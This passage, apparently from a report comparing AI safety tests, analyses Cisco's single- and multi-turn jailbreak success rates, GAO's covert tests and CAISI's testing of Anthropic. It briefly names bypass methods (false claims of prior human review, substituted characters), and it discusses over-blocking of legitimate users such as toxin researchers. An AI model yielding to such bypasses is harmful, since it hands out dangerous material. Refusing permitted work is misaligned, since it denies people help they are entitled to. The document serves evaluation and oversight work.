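A model's single-turn rate was a poor predictor of its multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but its multi-turn rate was more than twice as high. Amazon's three Nova models did better over several turns than on single prompts.

The Nova results are a reason not to read the last column as the effect of a conversation. Conley and Chang call their design paired, but they ran both kinds of test on each model, not on each request. The single prompts and multi-turn attacks came from separate collections, so differences in topic and technique could account for some of the change.

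The researchers selected the attack prompts partly for their high success rate, not as a sample of what people send, and they caution that the results don't estimate how common such failures are in the real world. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing records without judging the answers again, and they don't say how many labels came from people and how many from software.

Small differences between models mean little. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 had the two lowest multi-turn rates, and the 3.3-point gap between them is within the range of chance even if every attack is independent. The attacks probably aren't independent, since all 6,986 came from only 1,456 conversations. The much larger gaps near the top of the table would still be too large to attribute to chance after any reasonable correction for this.

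Conley and Chang propose that companies review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that condition, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. A model that failed 60% of each test would not be reviewed under this rule. The rule can identify models whose single-turn score is misleading, but an operator would also need a limit on the rates themselves.

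#### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues in its summary of the study that if no model can resist repeated attacks, protection has to move outside the model. It says the findings are meant to inform products like its own Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest doesn't by itself make the numbers suspect, and the report describes the limits of the tests. But the recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the researchers didn't repeat the attacks with an external filter in place. The study therefore can't show how much such a filter, from Cisco or anyone else, would help.

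The summary also suggests that models with wider gaps tend to come from companies that publicly emphasise capability, and those with narrower gaps from companies that emphasise safety. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only five companies and no objective way to sort them.

### How settings change the result

The best-controlled comparison in Cisco's study tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, using the same prompts and test software. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 43.47% of the time with reasoning on and 88.30% of the time with it off. For single-turn attacks, the rates were 23.98% and 34.15%. The 45-point difference in the multi-turn results is far too large to be chance.

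Conley and Chang point out that people who use a product may not know which setting it runs on. A business could sensibly turn reasoning off to save time and money, but its customers would then get a much less resistant chatbot under the same model name. Conley and Chang want companies to publish the safety effects of such settings alongside capability scores. That seems right, though they tested only one model, and reasoning may not have the same effect in others. Their result is consistent with OpenAI's decision in 2025 to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

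Moderation can also depend on the type of account. SpaceXAI told GAO that this is true of its own moderation, and that the paid US accounts the investigators used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop. The company presumably meant that GAO had tested a more permissive version than some other users get. That may be true, but it is only a partial defence, because a malicious person can also pay for an account. To measure the difference, a tester would have to send the same requests through a new free account, an established paid one and at least one account in another country.

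### Official and standard programmes

Governments also test safeguards with the companies' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has examined models from several companies. According to teiss, Anthropic gave CAISI access to public and unreleased models, along with documentation of known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms. GAO's investigators had only the access available to an ordinary customer.

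The published findings from government testing of Anthropic's safeguards date from September 2025, so they describe older versions. Anthropic said then that false claims that human review had already taken place, and substituted characters, could get around its safety mechanisms, and that it had fixed both problems. CyberScoop, which describes work with both the US and UK governments, reported that another weakness was so serious that Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that giving government testers deeper access can help them find more sophisticated vulnerabilities.

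A tester with documentation can attack each layer of the safeguards separately and tell the company what to repair, whereas a covert tester who succeeds usually can't tell which layer failed. The drawback of testing with the company's help is that the public learns of the results largely through the company. The findings from Anthropic's work with CAISI list weaknesses and repairs but don't include a success rate or the number of attempts, so nobody can use them to judge whether the safeguards improved over the following year.

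PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. These concerns affect how much an outsider can infer if the centre tests a product and publishes nothing, but they don't cast doubt on the earlier findings.

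Standard benchmarks give every model the same prompts and produce reproducible scores. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has more than 43,000 adversarial prompts in 12 hazard categories, and HarmBench, a widely used research benchmark, covers 510 harmful behaviours. Conley and Chang object that both include only single-turn tests, a limit that AILuminate's developers acknowledge. In Cisco's data, a single-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.4's failures.

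A 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company could therefore report steady progress on such a benchmark just by releasing more capable models. Scores on tests in which the attacker adapts correlated relatively weakly with ability, so these tests probably add information that a fixed benchmark doesn't.

### Over-blocking in live products

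Neither GAO's test nor Cisco's measured how often the products refuse legitimate questions, because both were designed to test whether people could obtain harmful material. A chatbot that refused every request would have passed GAO's test and scored a perfect 0% in Cisco's. Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate could therefore come from good judgement or from excessive caution.

The most useful figures on live products still come from the companies that run them. Anthropic's latest filters and Microsoft's filters each stopped or flagged well under 1% of real traffic, but an average over all users is a poor guide to how often this happens to people whose work resembles the content the filters are designed to detect.

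Suppose a system flags 500 of every million messages, or 0.05%. If 1,000 of the million come from people who study toxins or infectious diseases, and half of the flags fall on those messages, the system flags 250, or a quarter, of their messages and only about 0.025% of everyone else's.

OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. But a researcher who asks a short technical question provides almost no context, and if the researcher explains the purpose, the chatbot can't check whether the explanation is true. GAO's investigators were doing legitimate work, but the company suspended one investigator's account. It had good reason to, since nothing in the conversation could have shown that the user worked for Congress.

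Moderation by account type shifts some of the burden from one group of users to another. If free and foreign accounts are treated more strictly, a public-health worker in a poor country may be refused an answer that a colleague in the United States receives. An outside tester could measure this without harmful prompts by having specialists write ordinary questions from their work and submitting them from several types of account. This test would cost less and be safer than GAO's, and it would measure the false-positive rate, which the attack tests do not.

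### Why the results don't fit into one ranking

The tests differ in almost everything that affects the result.

| | GAO | Conley and Chang | CAISI's work with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | Four consumer products | 15 models through programming interfaces | Public and unreleased models, with documentation |
| Who attacked | Investigators, covertly | Cisco's collection of attacks | Government specialists, with the company's help |
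| Unit of the result | One scenario per platform | Prompt, or multi-turn attack | Individual weakness |
| Result | Usable information from all four | 2–65% single-turn, 8–88% multi-turn | Weaknesses found and repaired |

The results in the three columns can't simply be combined, because the same name can refer to different systems. Claude, for example, appears in all three, but GAO tested it as a consumer product, Cisco tested five Claude models without the product around them, and CAISI had access to versions that the public has never used. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11% in Cisco's tests is compatible with GAO's success against Claude, because an investigator with 12 hours can try many times and needs only one plan.

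Even Cisco's two sets of results can't be combined without choosing an arbitrary weight for each. GPT-5.4 does far better than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts (2.74% against 34.05%, where lower is better) but worse over several turns (24.68% against 7.89%). A weighted average ranks GPT-5.4 first only if the multi-turn tests count for less than 65% of the total. The right weight depends on how people use the product, so experiments can't determine it.

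The choice of topics also affects the measured success rate. Across the 15 models Cisco tested, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61% of the time in one category of harm and 4% in another. Each model faced only about five attacks in most categories, so an operator who cares about one kind of harm can't get a reliable figure for it from this study. The operator would learn more by sending a few hundred matched requests on that topic through the product, with the settings and account types its users will have.
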